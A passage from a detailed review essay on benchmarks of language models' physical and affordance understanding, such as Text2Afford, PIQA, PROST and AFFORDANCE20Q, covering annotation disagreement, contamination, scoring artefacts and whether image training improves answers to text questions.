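Text2Afford also averaged the predictions of text-only models with those of models that used images. This raised a RoBERTa model's score from 0.64 to 0.79, one of the largest gains in the paper, while a similar BART model fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62 or 0.64. RoBERTa gained as much from ViLT as from CLIP, although ViLT, an image-and-text model, scored no higher than 0.44 by itself, which is worse than guessing. A gain this large from ViLT is strange, especially since the formula always gave the image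 model more than half the weight. Averaging RoBERTa with a second text-only model would have shown whether the images were responsible for the gain.

### When the sentence doesn't settle it

Annotator agreement was below 0.4 on 2,025 of the 35,520 questions. The three postgraduates also answered 200 of these, and in most cases they felt that the sentence didn't contain enough information. For example, one sentence describes a system made mainly from tree branches, lime and sawdust, and the question is whether a person can sit on the branches. People can generally sit on branches, but these may be part of a wall or ground into a mixture.

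Pictures of the actual objects would have resolved some of these disagreements. Annotators disagreed about whether a person can lift "the table", which depends on its size and material, and a photograph would give a good idea of both. They also disagreed about whether a person can throw a cat. People already know how big cats are, so they presumably disagreed about whether the question meant what is possible or what is acceptable.

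ChatGPT tended to make more mistakes on objects that annotators disagreed about. Among the most frequent objects, its error rate and annotator agreement correlated at −0.58. Some of its errors may therefore reflect missing information or debatable labels, so even a better model might not avoid all of them.

Other mistakes had little to do with missing visual information. For "table salt", one of the older text-only models ranked sitting as the most likely action, apparently because it confused table salt with a table. The top answers for "the window sill" included looking through it. A picture of salt might have prevented the first error, but so would understanding that "table" in "table salt" only identifies the kind of salt.

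Adak and colleagues write in their limitations that the lack of visual information may have reduced the models' performance, since some affordances may depend more on vision than others. This is plausible for sitting, which was among the actions annotators found hardest to agree on, because a short sentence seldom includes how high or rigid a surface is. But it is only a suggestion, which the researchers could have tested by checking whether pictures helped more with sitting and looking through than with feeding or rowing.

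### Later uses of the dataset

Adak and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on Text2Afford and reported that this raised its scores on two other written tests, by six points on PROST and four on PIQA. For each test, they also added 500 of its own questions to the training data, so some of the gain may have come from those.

Other researchers have mainly cited the original results. *Proposition of Affordance-Driven Environment Recognition Framework Using Symbol Networks* (2025) cites them as evidence of significant limitations in current models, including state-of-the-art ones. Jiang and colleagues list Text2Afford among the tests that give away an object's identity, and tested 15 newer models on their own guessing game instead. No one appears to have published Text2Afford scores for the stronger models released since 2024.

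Newer models would probably score much higher on Text2Afford. ChatGPT's 0.41 came from a version of GPT-3.5. In Gjerde and colleagues' *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), GPT-3.5 got only 52.3% of the substitution tasks right, even when prompted to reason step by step, while GPT-4o did about as well as people. Newer models would still lose points on Text2Afford for answering that a person can push a bench.

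## Do text benchmarks measure physical understanding or remembered facts?

Every question in Text2Afford names the object, so a model could get many of them right by recalling, for example, that people sit on benches, without considering how high or sturdy a bench is. Ordinary writing often links objects to their uses. In *Unsupervised Inference of Object Affordance from Text Corpora*, Persiani and Hellström (2019) extracted object-action pairs from text and used them to train programs that predict affordances from word vectors.

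Remembered links between objects and their uses are often enough for general affordances, but not when an object is broken, unfamiliar or needed for an unusual job. To test whether models can do more than remember, researchers have asked about properties instead of names, reworded questions and, most recently, hidden the object.

### Judging by name and judging by properties

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, had annotators look at 1,024 objects in photographs and record which of 50 properties each object had, such as being squishy or expensive, and which actions came to mind. In one task, models then judged whether an object and an affordance go together, such as "boots" and "lace up". In another, they judged whether an affordance and a property go together, such as "shatter" and "rigid", with no object mentioned. People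 who hear that something shattered can easily infer that it was rigid.

The main measure was F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Here *P* is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, and *R* is the share of true pairs it answers "yes" to. A perfect model scores 1. The table gives F1 for all pairs together and as an average over affordances, which counts rare affordances as much as common ones. BERT was the best of four text-only models. "Simple guess" is the better of flipping a coin and always giving the most common answer.

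| Terms | Measure | Simple guess | BERT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and affordance | All pairs | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Object and affordance | Average over affordances | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Affordance and property | All pairs | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Affordance and property | Average over affordances | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Forbes and colleagues concluded that models like BERT learn only the associations that people write down explicitly. The drop from 0.88 on names to 0.37 on properties seems to support this, but simple guessing also scored much lower on properties. BERT beat guessing by 0.14 on properties and by 0.06 on names. The expert judged 50 examples per task and did not see the photographs behind the labels. On all pairs together, the expert barely beat BERT at matching affordances with properties. The gap is much wider when scores are averaged over affordances,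 so BERT was probably worse than a person, but it is hard to say by how much.

BERT did best with functional properties, such as being used for cooking, and generally worst with perceptual ones, such as being smooth. Reporting bias would explain this, because people who write about using an object seldom mention that it is smooth. Forbes and colleagues also found that BERT did no better with more common words, and inferred that progress would require new model designs rather than more data. But comparing words within one model is weak evidence about what a larger model would learn from more text. GPT-3 later distinguished Erik's shirt from his glasses, which BERT could not do.

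### Two ways to make a pillow

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tested models on practical problems instead of pairs of terms. Each item has a goal and two possible solutions. To make an outdoor pillow, for example, one solution is to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, and the other is to do the same with a trash bag. A correct choice can come from understanding that a bag is flexible and a can isn't, or from a remembered fact about inflated bags.

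When Bisk and colleagues first asked people to think of tasks and tools, people mostly named forks, knives, hammers and drills. So the researchers showed their writers projects from Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself instructions, and asked for a goal, a correct solution and a subtly wrong one. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only a word or two.

RoBERTa, the best of the three models tested, got 77% right after training on more than 16,000 of these items. Guessing would give 50%, and a majority vote among people got 95%. RoBERTa was right 90% of the time when the solutions differed by the word "spoon" and 75% of the time for "water", but it was close to chance for "before", "after", "top" and "bottom". It seems to have learned what typical objects are for but has trouble with anything more flexible.

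Bisk and colleagues also tried to remove wording clues. They trained BERT on 5,000 items, used it to turn the remaining items into vectors, and discarded those whose vectors let simple classifiers predict the answer. This procedure can't distinguish wording clues from knowledge of objects, so it probably discarded some questions that BERT could answer from such knowledge. BERT then scored lowest of the three models. The early gap between models and people therefore came partly from how the researchers chose the items.

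### Swapping "most" for "least"

*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) contains 18,736 questions generated from 14 templates, covering ten concepts such as stacking, rolling and grasping. In one, a pillow, a pen, a coin and a glass fall from a balcony, and the model has to choose the one most likely to break. The dataset makes some shortcuts easier to detect because it lists the objects in every possible order and includes a version of each question with "most" and "least", or a similar pair, reversed.

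Averaging scores across these variations can hide how a model chose its answers. Suppose a model always chooses the heaviest of four objects. It gets every question about the heaviest object right and every question about the lightest wrong, so it averages 50%, twice what guessing would give. Only the difference between its scores on the two versions shows that it ignored whether the question asked for the heaviest or the lightest. A model that always picks the first object listed gets exactly 25%, the same as guessing, because the right answer comes first in a quarter of the orders.

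General text-only models averaged between 24% and 33% accuracy. UnifiedQA, which had extra training on answering questions, reached 47%. Across all models, accuracy was 40% when the right object came last in the list and 9% when it came third. Reversing the superlative changed accuracy by about 18 points on average.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues took these results as support for the idea that a lack of real-world experience limits such models. But a model that avoids the third object in a list has a problem with lists, and it's not obvious that pictures would fix it. UnifiedQA got worse at PROST after training on PIQA, although both tests are about everyday physics, so some of what it learned must have been specific to PIQA's style. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues warned that a high PROST score wouldn't guarantee physical reasoning either, because a model could train on similar sentences.

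GPT-4's score also depended heavily on the form of the question. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *NEWTON*, asked models to rate objects on properties such as brittleness, using a three-point scale. They also described situations and asked models to choose among four objects, such as which to put at the bottom of a backpack. GPT-4 scored 50% on the ratings and 88% on the situations, even though the situations require similar knowledge and don't mention the relevant property.

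The published human figure for the ratings, 84%, is a ceiling. Matching the majority answer earns credit only in proportion to how many annotators agreed, so even a model that always matched it would score about 84%. Wang and colleagues also kept only objects that people had rated at one end of the scale, so the middle answer was always wrong, and a model that chose it when uncertain would lose marks.

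### What does a high PIQA score mean now?

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. No English PIQA score seems to be public for the leading models of 2026, but some have been tested on a successor, *Global PIQA* (2025), which more than 350 researchers wrote in 141 language varieties. One part has questions that native speakers wrote about everyday life, often including local foods and customs. The other has 103 questions translated from English, each with four options. Some commercial systems from 2026 averaged over 90% across languages on both parts. The best open-weight model in the study, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 82% on the translated questions, and 91% in languages with plenty of available text.

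The failures are more informative than the averages. On the translated questions, the best score by any model was 33% in Ekpeye and 37% in Idoma, two Nigerian languages, where random guessing would score 25%. Objects behave the same way whatever language describes them, so these low scores must mostly reflect poor knowledge of the languages. In Lingala, the best score was 92% on translated questions but only 72% on questions written by speakers, which suggests gaps in local knowledge. Some of that knowledge isn't physical, because many contributors submitted questions that weren't strictly about physical properties, and the organizers widened the scope to include them.

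Models may also do well on the original PIQA because their training text included the questions or the web pages behind them, which researchers call contamination. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, flagged 29% of PIQA items for overlap with the training text, and GPT-3 scored three points lower on the rest. GPT-3's training text included some of the pages that PIQA's writers had used for inspiration. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) flagged 55% of items and estimated that contamination added about eight points. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) also found substantial overlap with the first Llama model's training text and with the Pile, a widely used public collection.

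Other searches found very little overlap. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports little between PIQA and a 100-billion-token sample of educational web pages, and *FLUX* (2026) found only eight PIQA items in about 60 billion tokens. These searches differed from the Llama 3 check in both the text they covered and the methods they used. The Llama 3 check counted shared runs of eight tokens, which ordinary instructions for cutting up a plastic bottle could easily share with a PIQA item, while the FLUX search looked for exact or nearly exact copies. Flagged items might also be easier for reasons other than memory, since common phrases tend to describe common activities. Most of the overlap may come from training on the same sort of how-to pages that inspired PIQA. A model can use such a page to answer without working anything out, but people also use instructions to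 learn tasks such as separating eggs.

Models may also choose answers using clues in the wording. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses how a description of an everyday activity continues. When they deleted the description or replaced it with filler text, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. An early language model wrote the wrong endings, many of which were ungrammatical or absurd.

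PIQA should be less vulnerable, because people wrote both the correct and incorrect solutions, which have nearly the same length and much the same vocabulary. The results of deleting PIQA's goals would also be harder to interpret. A model that hadn't read that the goal is a pillow could still reject the tin can using physical knowledge rather than a quirk of wording, since blowing into a can and tying it up makes little sense for any purpose.

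Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight models on PIQA and on a paraphrased version, and the models ranked in much the same order on both. The exact wording therefore doesn't explain why some models beat others, although it could still raise every model's score. PIQA and three other commonsense tests best predicted performance on two other tasks, one about the physical plausibility of events and one about what people falsely believe. Tests of physical knowledge showed little sign of predicting physical tasks in particular. A high PIQA score seems to be better evidence that a model handles everyday situations well than that it understands objects.

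### A guessing game with the name hidden

AFFORDANCE20Q, the 2026 test by Jiang and colleagues, does not give the model the object's name. The model must identify which one of eight listed affordances the hidden object has, and it can ask up to 20 yes/no questions about the object.

Suppose the object is a knife and the right answer is "pierce through". The model could ask whether the object is metal or whether it has a pointed part. Each question must be about a single property of material, shape, size or surface, so the model can't ask whether the object is a tool or what people use it for. A language model, Qwen3-14B, checks that each question follows the rules and answers it using a written list of the object's properties. The 1,009 games cover 454 objects and 59 affordances.

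Five people played 30% of the games, and 15 models played all of them. Random guessing would win 12.5% of the time. The table includes a program that is given the answer in advance and picks the questions that best point to it, and another that asks the same 20 questions in every game.

| Player | Games won | Average questions in games won |
|---|---|---|
| Program that knows the answer | 100% | 2.5 |
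| People | 64.2% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
| Program with fixed questions | 24.8% | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 14.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 learned from images as well as text, yet people beat them by 18 and 29 points. A lack of images in training therefore can't fully explain why models do badly at this game. Stronger models have come out since, so 45.9% is not a limit on what language models can do.

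### Were the models recalling or inferring?

Jiang and colleagues also gave the models the object's name in 295 of the games and let them choose an affordance straight away. The models scored between 54.6% and 75.6%, far higher than on the same games with the name hidden. Jiang and colleagues present this as evidence of the recall shortcut.

It shows that a name is very useful, but not that the models used it as a shortcut. A model that reads "knife" can infer that the object is thin, rigid and sharp, and reason from those properties to piercing. With the name, the model also doesn't need to ask questions. Jiang and colleagues could have separated these advantages by giving the models the list of properties without the name. They already had the lists, because Qwen3-14B used them to answer questions.

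Even with the name, the best model missed about a quarter of the games, though some of those misses may be debatable. Three new annotators checked a sample of the labels that record which objects have which affordances, and their majority view matched 85.2% of them. Each game depends on eight labels. If disagreement were equally likely for every label, the new annotators would accept all eight in only 0.852⁸, or 28%, of games. Disagreements probably cluster around a few difficult affordances, which would raise that figure, but some games are still likely to have a second defensible answer, which would lower people's scores as well as models'.

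A model might also work out what the hidden object is and then recall its use. To check, Jiang and colleagues showed each of four models its own questions, with the answers, from 200 games it had won and asked it to name the object. The models succeeded in only 3.5% to 9.2% of cases, so they seldom knew exactly what the object was. They might still have relied on recall, because a model that mistakes a knife for a dagger fails this check but can still remember that blades pierce things.

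In another 30 games, Jiang and colleagues changed the object's properties. For example, they made a bladed tool soft and flexible, so that a previously wrong affordance became correct and the usual one became a tempting mistake.

| Model | Original games won (of 30) | Altered games won (of 30) | Altered games in which it chose the usual affordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 15 | 0 |
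| GPT-5 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 15 | 0 |

With only 30 games, a drop like GPT-5's could easily be due to chance. The models rarely chose the usual affordance by mistake, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that they were reasoning from properties. But with the name hidden, the models had no information that the object was normally sharp, so there was little reason for them to make that mistake. A harder test of recall would be to tell the model that the object is a knife and that its blade is soft.

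In *POSQA*, Shu, Han and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on size, asking which of two named things is bigger. The things ranged from a proton to the universe, and some questions gave the two sizes but swapped them. Measured against the real sizes, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 73% with no sizes given and 29% with swapped ones, so it followed the false information 71% of the time. Shu and colleagues regard this as a weakness because a misleading prompt can easily deceive the model. But when a question describes a cracked mug, a good reader should believe the description over what is usually true of mugs.

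### Why did the models lose?

Winning the game takes good questions as well as knowledge of objects. The models' first few questions usually narrowed down the options, but they learned little after about the fifth. In one game with a knife, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had enough information to choose "pierce through" after three questions but used all 20 before giving that answer. MiniMax-M2.5 gathered similar evidence but inferred the wrong affordance. GPT-5 mini lost 36% of its games because it asked three questions in a row that broke the rules. Excluding those games raises its success rate from 22.8% to 35.8%.

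Some of the answers to the questions were also wrong. Jiang and colleagues compared 300 of Qwen3-14B's answers with human ones and found that 93.4% matched overall, but only 84.8% matched on questions about size. If errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 0.934¹⁰, or about 51%, and for 18 answers it is about 29%. Most long games would therefore contain at least one wrong answer. These errors seem to affect the results less than this suggests, because replacing Qwen3-14B with GPT-5, which matched people on 95.5% of answers, changed the success rates of six models by at most 2.6 points.

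The hardest affordance was sinking in water, which the models identified in only 3.8% of games, compared with 55.2% for conducting heat. If an object is metal, it usually conducts heat. Whether an object sinks depends on its material, whether it is hollow and whether it absorbs water, and a photograph may not show any of these. The models seem to have had more trouble combining properties than recognizing especially visual ones.

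Written rules helped with some of this. Jiang and colleagues used a language model and databases of everyday facts to produce rules, for example that an object can pierce things if one of its parts is pointed, rigid and thin. Success rose by an average of 17.7 points when the right affordance had a rule and fell by 25.0 points when it had none. Much of the change came from models favouring affordances that had rules. But even when five of the seven wrong affordances had rules too, a rule for the right one raised success by 11.8 points for open models and 7.5 for closed ones. A few lines of text could probably supply at least part of what the models lacked.

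### Questions that never reach the test

Test writers want questions with clear answers, so they often drop the ones that annotators disagree on. Annotators who have only the text are likely to disagree most about affordances that they would need to see the object to judge. Text2Afford is unusual in keeping such questions, including whether a person can lift "the table".

Suppose a team writes 100 yes/no questions and keeps only those on which all three annotators agree. Eighty of the 100 can be answered from the text, and the annotators agree on 76 of those. The other 20 depend on details that people can learn only by seeing the object, so the annotators guess. Three people guessing at random all agree a quarter of the time, so the team keeps five of these questions. The finished test has 81 questions, and the share that depends on seeing the object has fallen from 20% to 6%.

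A model that answers every text question correctly and guesses on the rest would get about 90% of the original questions right, but 97% of those on the finished test. A model that could see the objects would have no advantage, because the "correct" answers to the five surviving questions are only guesses that happened to match.

Benchmarks differ in how they select questions and in what their annotators see. Bisk and colleagues removed PIQA items with low agreement, which often required expert knowledge. Wang and colleagues kept a NEWTON rating only if at least three-quarters of the annotators agreed and the rating was at one end of the scale. Their annotators saw pictures of ten randomly chosen examples of each kind of object, which could help them agree about mugs in general but not about one particular mug. Forbes and colleagues showed annotators photographs of the actual objects but gave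 the models only words.

Jiang and colleagues excluded affordances that people couldn't deduce from an object's material, shape, size and surface, such as a microwave's ability to heat food. If an affordance depended on a missing detail, they could add that detail to the object's list of properties. Their game therefore tests what a model can do with details that somebody has already noticed and written down.

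A benchmark that drops the questions its text can't answer is a poor guide to whether sight matters, although dropping them makes sense. A text-only model that gets nearly all the remaining questions right didn't need images for those, but it might still need them for the ones that annotators couldn't agree on. A low score is also hard to interpret. The model might fail because it lacks the annotators' lifelong experience of seeing and handling objects, but it might also fail because of the order of the options, as on PROST, or because it barely knows the language, as in Ekpeye.

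### A test that could separate the explanations

Suppose you want to test whether a model knows if an umbrella with all its cloth removed will keep the rain off. You could present the same umbrella in several ways.

| Version | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Name | "An umbrella" |
| Name and alteration | "An umbrella with all its cloth removed" |
| Description without the name | "A metal rod with eight thin ribs spreading from the top and nothing between them" |
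| Photograph | A picture of the bare umbrella |

A sensible reader given only the name would answer "yes", which is right for most umbrellas but wrong for this one. A model that still answers "yes" after reading that the cloth is gone is probably recalling the usual use. A model that answers correctly when given both the name and the alteration, but fails when the description omits the name, may need a familiar name to infer an object's uses from its properties. Another version should add a waterproof sheet stretched over the ribs, to detect models that answer "no" whenever an object sounds odd.

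Every version would give the model its information at the start, so the model wouldn't need to be good at asking questions. The object names, property lists and altered objects from Jiang and colleagues could supply much of the written part.

As with the cracked mug, the photograph would show a need for sight only if the model did better with it than with a full description. The model probably wouldn't do better with a photograph of the bare umbrella, since a few words can describe everything relevant, so the test would also need objects that are hard to describe, such as an oddly carved chair back. Researchers would have to check that people can answer from the description, and also ask each question without the photograph, because models can guess the answers to many questions about pictures.

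The correct answers should come from trying the objects. Someone can hold the umbrella under a shower or check whether a hand fits through the gaps in the chair back, so a benchmark can keep a question even if people who have only read it disagree on the answer. If seeing an object helps, it should help most on the questions those readers disagreed on.

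## Does training on images improve a model's answers to text questions?

Han and colleagues varied the text that models learned from and tested them with pictures. Other researchers have done the reverse, using text-only questions to compare models trained with and without images. If a model learns something about umbrellas from images that it doesn't learn from text, a vision-language model should answer written questions about umbrellas better than a text-only model does.

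Most of these comparisons test knowledge of objects' properties, and few directly test what someone could do with the objects. They are still relevant to affordances, which depend partly on those properties. For example, whether a person can lift a table depends on its weight.

### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison of models trained with and without images has to match their size, the amount and kind of text they learned from, and their later tuning. Tuning matters because a model trained to follow instructions may produce a clear answer where an untuned model with the same information produces a rambling one. Vision-language models may also do worse on written questions simply because their training usually included a picture and the questions don't.

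Captions make it hard to tell whether a model learned from the images themselves. A model usually needs captions to learn from images, and they are unusual text because their writers were looking at the thing they described. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) compared Wikipedia with Visual Genome, whose annotators described pictures. For objects that nearly always have one colour, the colour most often attached to the object matched people's answer 35.5% of the time in Wikipedia and 80.2% of the time in Visual Genome. Wikipedia's top colour for penguins was blue, because it has an entry on a species named the blue penguin. A model could therefore learn a lot about colour from descriptions of pictures without using the pictures.

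Suppose a model scores *A* after training on ordinary text, *B* after training on captions as well, and *C* after training on the captions' images too. The total gain is *C* − *A*, of which *B* − *A* comes from the captions and *C* − *B* from the images. Researchers can't calculate the gain from the images without a model trained on the captions but not the images.

### Small gains on practical problems

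Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021), in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, trained text-only counterparts of two vision-language models based on BERT. VideoBERT had learned from about 300,000 cooking videos and transcripts of their speech, and VisualBERT from photographs with five captions each. Each counterpart had the same design, number of parameters and training text as the original, but was trained without images.

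They then tested all the models on PIQA's two-choice practical problems. The first two columns of figures come from classifiers trained on each model's frozen vectors. For the last column, training could also adjust the model's final layer.

| Trained on | Simple classifier | Larger classifier | Final layer also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (BERT) | 55.4% | 58.0% | 60.1% |
| Cooking transcripts | 57.9% | 59.0% | 62.4% |
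| Cooking transcripts and video | 58.5% | 58.6% | 63.7% |
| Captions | 54.8% | 56.8% | 58.6% |
| Captions and photographs | 55.8% | 59.1% | 61.7% |

Images raised the score in five of the six comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and lowered it by 0.4 points in the other. Training on transcripts of cooks explaining what they were doing put a model 1.9 points above BERT, and adding video raised the score by an average of only 0.5 points more. The transcripts seem to have helped more than the video.

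Photographs added more, about 2.1 points on average. But training on captions alone had left that model 1.1 points below BERT, so about half of the gain only made up for that loss. Captions may have lowered the score because they describe scenes and seldom explain how to do anything.

The gains were largest when the two solutions differed by only a word or two, where the answer is most likely to depend on a particular object or material. Yun and colleagues looked through the errors and found no consistent difference between the two kinds of model, even on questions about cooking. They concluded that the gains were too small to show that training on images helps with language in general. But guessing would score 50%, and none of these models got far above that, so comparing them is a poor way to find out what images could add.

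Another experiment tested whether a model's vector for "knife" differs between sentences about sharp knives and dull ones. A classifier could recover the adjective from the noun's vector more than 98% of the time, whether or not the model had been trained on images. But the adjective was in the sentence, so the model only had to carry it over to the noun's vector. The result doesn't show that either model had learned what a sharp knife can do that a dull one can't.

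### Colour and material, but not size

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on visual facts. They tested BERT and Oscar, a vision-language model built on BERT, on completing sentences about the usual colour, shape or material of an object. They trained a prompt for each model so that poor wording wouldn't hide what the model had learned. The last column shows results for a copy of BERT that they trained on captions to imitate Oscar's predictions.

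| Property | BERT | Oscar | BERT trained to imitate Oscar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 47.4% | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| Shape | 76.1% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| Material | 45.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

Oscar had an unfair advantage because it had trained on some of the Visual Genome data that the correct answers came from. CLIP had not trained on that data, but when the researchers tested all three models with a trained classifier instead, CLIP scored 63.8% on colour, about the same as Oscar (63.1%) and higher than BERT (51.4%). So the overlap doesn't explain the whole gain over BERT.

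Training on images made almost no difference to judgements of relative size. Trained prompts lowered the size scores. Without them, BERT scored 80.0 and Oscar 79.5 on which object is larger, and 67.1 and 67.7 on which is smaller. The size result matters more for affordances than the colour result does.

To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, Zhang and colleagues trained another BERT from scratch on the text of Oscar's captions. It matched people's judgements of colour better than ordinary BERT but not as well as Oscar, so both the captions and the images seem to have helped. The copy that imitated Oscar also never processed an image, but Oscar's predictions could pass on what Oscar had learned from pictures, so the copy isn't a clean test of learning from text alone.

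*What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?* (Hagström and Johansson, 2022) compared four vision-language models with ordinary BERT and with three versions of BERT trained on the same text as two of the vision-language models. One test asked for the colours of 109 familiar objects. The other asked about 6,541 visual features that people had listed for concrete objects, such as a cherry's stalk.

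A vision-language model did best on the colour test. Second was a text-only model trained on the text used for LXMERT, another vision-language model, and it beat LXMERT. On the larger test, neither kind of model had a clear advantage. Hagström and Johansson found no significant difference between models trained on images and text-only models trained on visual text.

LXMERT's text includes questions about pictures as well as captions. A question such as "What colour is the bus?" prompts someone to write down a fact that a caption writer might leave out, so this text may be an especially good substitute for images. The vision-language models may also have scored lower because they were given no picture, particularly LXMERT, from which the researchers had to remove the parts that process images. Every model's score varied a lot with the wording of the question. The experiment shows that well-chosen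 text can teach a model much of what images would, but a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Can a model learn weight from pictures?

*Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence that images help. It compares BERT, CLIP and a GPT-style model, each with about 63 million parameters and trained from scratch on the same captions. Only CLIP was also trained on the pictures. The tests covered visual properties and "embodied" ones (weight, temperature and hardness), which people learn about partly by handling things. Every question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows OPT-175B, a much larger model trained only on ordinary text.

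| Property | GPT-style model, captions only | CLIP, captions and images | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 65.2% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Shape | 51.3% | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Size | 50.5% | 62.6% | 59.2% |
| Height | 50.0% | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| Material | 81.4% | 62.9% | 85.5% |
| Weight | 50.0% | 67.5% | 50.2% |
| Temperature | 57.7% | 64.8% | 59.8% |
| Hardness | 50.0% | 62.2% | 57.3% |

Increasing the size of text-only OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters raised their average visual score from 62.5% to 69.9%. Their average embodied score rose only from 50.2% to 55.8%, and their score for weight stayed at 50%. Li and colleagues concluded that text-only models can gain some visual knowledge as they grow but still struggle with embodied knowledge, which visual training improves.

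CLIP's image vectors tended to separate heavy things, such as an elephant, from light ones, such as a feather. A photograph doesn't show weight directly, but it gives a good idea of an object's size and material, which are clues to its weight.

However, the text-only scores for weight look too close to 50% to be the result of guessing. With 654 questions about weight, random guessing would typically give a score about two points above or below 50%. The smallest OPT model scored exactly 50.00% with every wording, and the other three averaged between 50.05% and 50.21%. More likely, these models nearly always picked the same word. Li and colleagues scored OPT by comparing two sentences, such as "A spoon is heavier than a toaster" and "A spoon is lighter than a toaster", and taking the one to which the model assigned a higher probability as its answer. If each word is correct for half the questions,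 a model that always picks "heavier" scores exactly 50%, regardless of what it has learned about the objects' weights.

CLIP couldn't fail in this way because the researchers compared both objects in each pair with the same phrase, such as "a photo of a heavy object", and chose the closer one. They also reported CLIP's results for whichever adjective worked best. They could have given OPT a fairer test by swapping the objects instead of the adjective. "A toaster is heavier than a spoon" and "A spoon is heavier than a toaster" contain the same words, so a general preference for "heavier" would cancel out.

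A further experiment supports this explanation. After training on just 16 examples, the ordinary text-only BERT improved from 50.4% to 64.7% on weight, close to the 67.5% that CLIP scored in the matched comparison. Sixteen examples can't teach a model what hundreds of objects weigh, so BERT had probably already learned some of this from text. But it barely improved on hardness, reaching 51.8%, and the best vision-language model in the study scored 83.9% on weight, so images may well help with these properties. Even so, the 50% scores are poor evidence that text can't teach them.

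### Rotten bananas

*WINOVIZ* (Jin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,380 questions about how objects look in different states. In one, a man finds that the only banana left for breakfast is rotten, and the model has to choose whether it is yellow, as bananas usually are, or brown. A harder version replaces "yellow" and "brown" with the colour of an egg yolk and the colour of a tree log. These questions are closer to particular affordances than questions about typical colours are, because the answer depends on what has happened to the object.

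All the models in the table received the questions without pictures. The researchers trained BERT and Oscar to judge whether one sentence follows from another, since neither could answer the questions without this training.

| Model | Trained on images? | Ordinary questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | No | 67.3% | 54.0% |
| Oscar-Large | Yes | 72.9% | 64.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | No | 73.3% | 52.8% |
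| LLaVA 13B | Yes | 79.5% | 56.8% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | No | 86.2% | 68.1% |

LLaVA is built on LLaMA 2 and scored about six points higher than it on the ordinary questions. Its advantage on the harder questions is less certain. The questions come in pairs with opposite answers, and LLaVA got both right in 17.1% of the harder pairs, compared with 20.5% for LLaMA 2.

Jin and colleagues attribute LLaVA's advantage to its training on captioned images. They also split about 160 questions into two steps, first working out an object's state from the story and then what it looks like in that state. LLaVA beat LLaMA 2 by 5.7 points on the first step and by 3.8 points, or about six questions, on the second. But if LLaVA had mainly learned what things look like, its lead should have been larger on the second step. Its extra training also included practice at following instructions, which could have helped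 with both steps.

FLAN-T5-XXL, a text-only model with slightly fewer parameters than LLaVA, scored nearly seven points higher on the ordinary questions. Its developers had tuned it on a wide range of written tasks, which seems to have helped at least as much as LLaVA's training on images.

### How people experience flowers

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested larger models on a much wider range of words. They used two existing sets of human ratings, one from 829 people and one from 3,500, which have 4,442 words in common. Seven of the 18 types of rating are non-sensorimotor, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six concern the senses, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it. The other five are motor ratings of how much a person experiences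 something through actions of the hand and arm, foot and leg, torso, mouth or head.

The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also trained on images. They had to change the wording to ask how much human beings experience something, because models asked about their own experience kept replying that they had no body.

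They compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less well than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of rating | Cases (four models × ratings) | No evidence that the model agreed less well |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
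| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and motor cases. Xu and colleagues also compared how the models and people arranged whole sets of words. In these arrangements, "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". The OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor ratings, but much worse on actions. The Google models did badly on both the senses and actions, with no significant difference between the two. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about bodily actions, or that learning about them may depend more on having a body.

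But a motor rating is not a question about an affordance. Someone can be sure that a person could sit on a bench without knowing how strongly people experience benches through their torsos. Xu and colleagues used other ratings to check the models' answers, including one for grasping, which is an affordance. GPT-4's grasp ratings correlated with people's at 0.88, compared with 0.66 for its ratings of hand and arm actions. They ran this check only where a model had already done well, so there is no figure for GPT-3.5 that would show whether images helped.

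### Was it the images or a better model?

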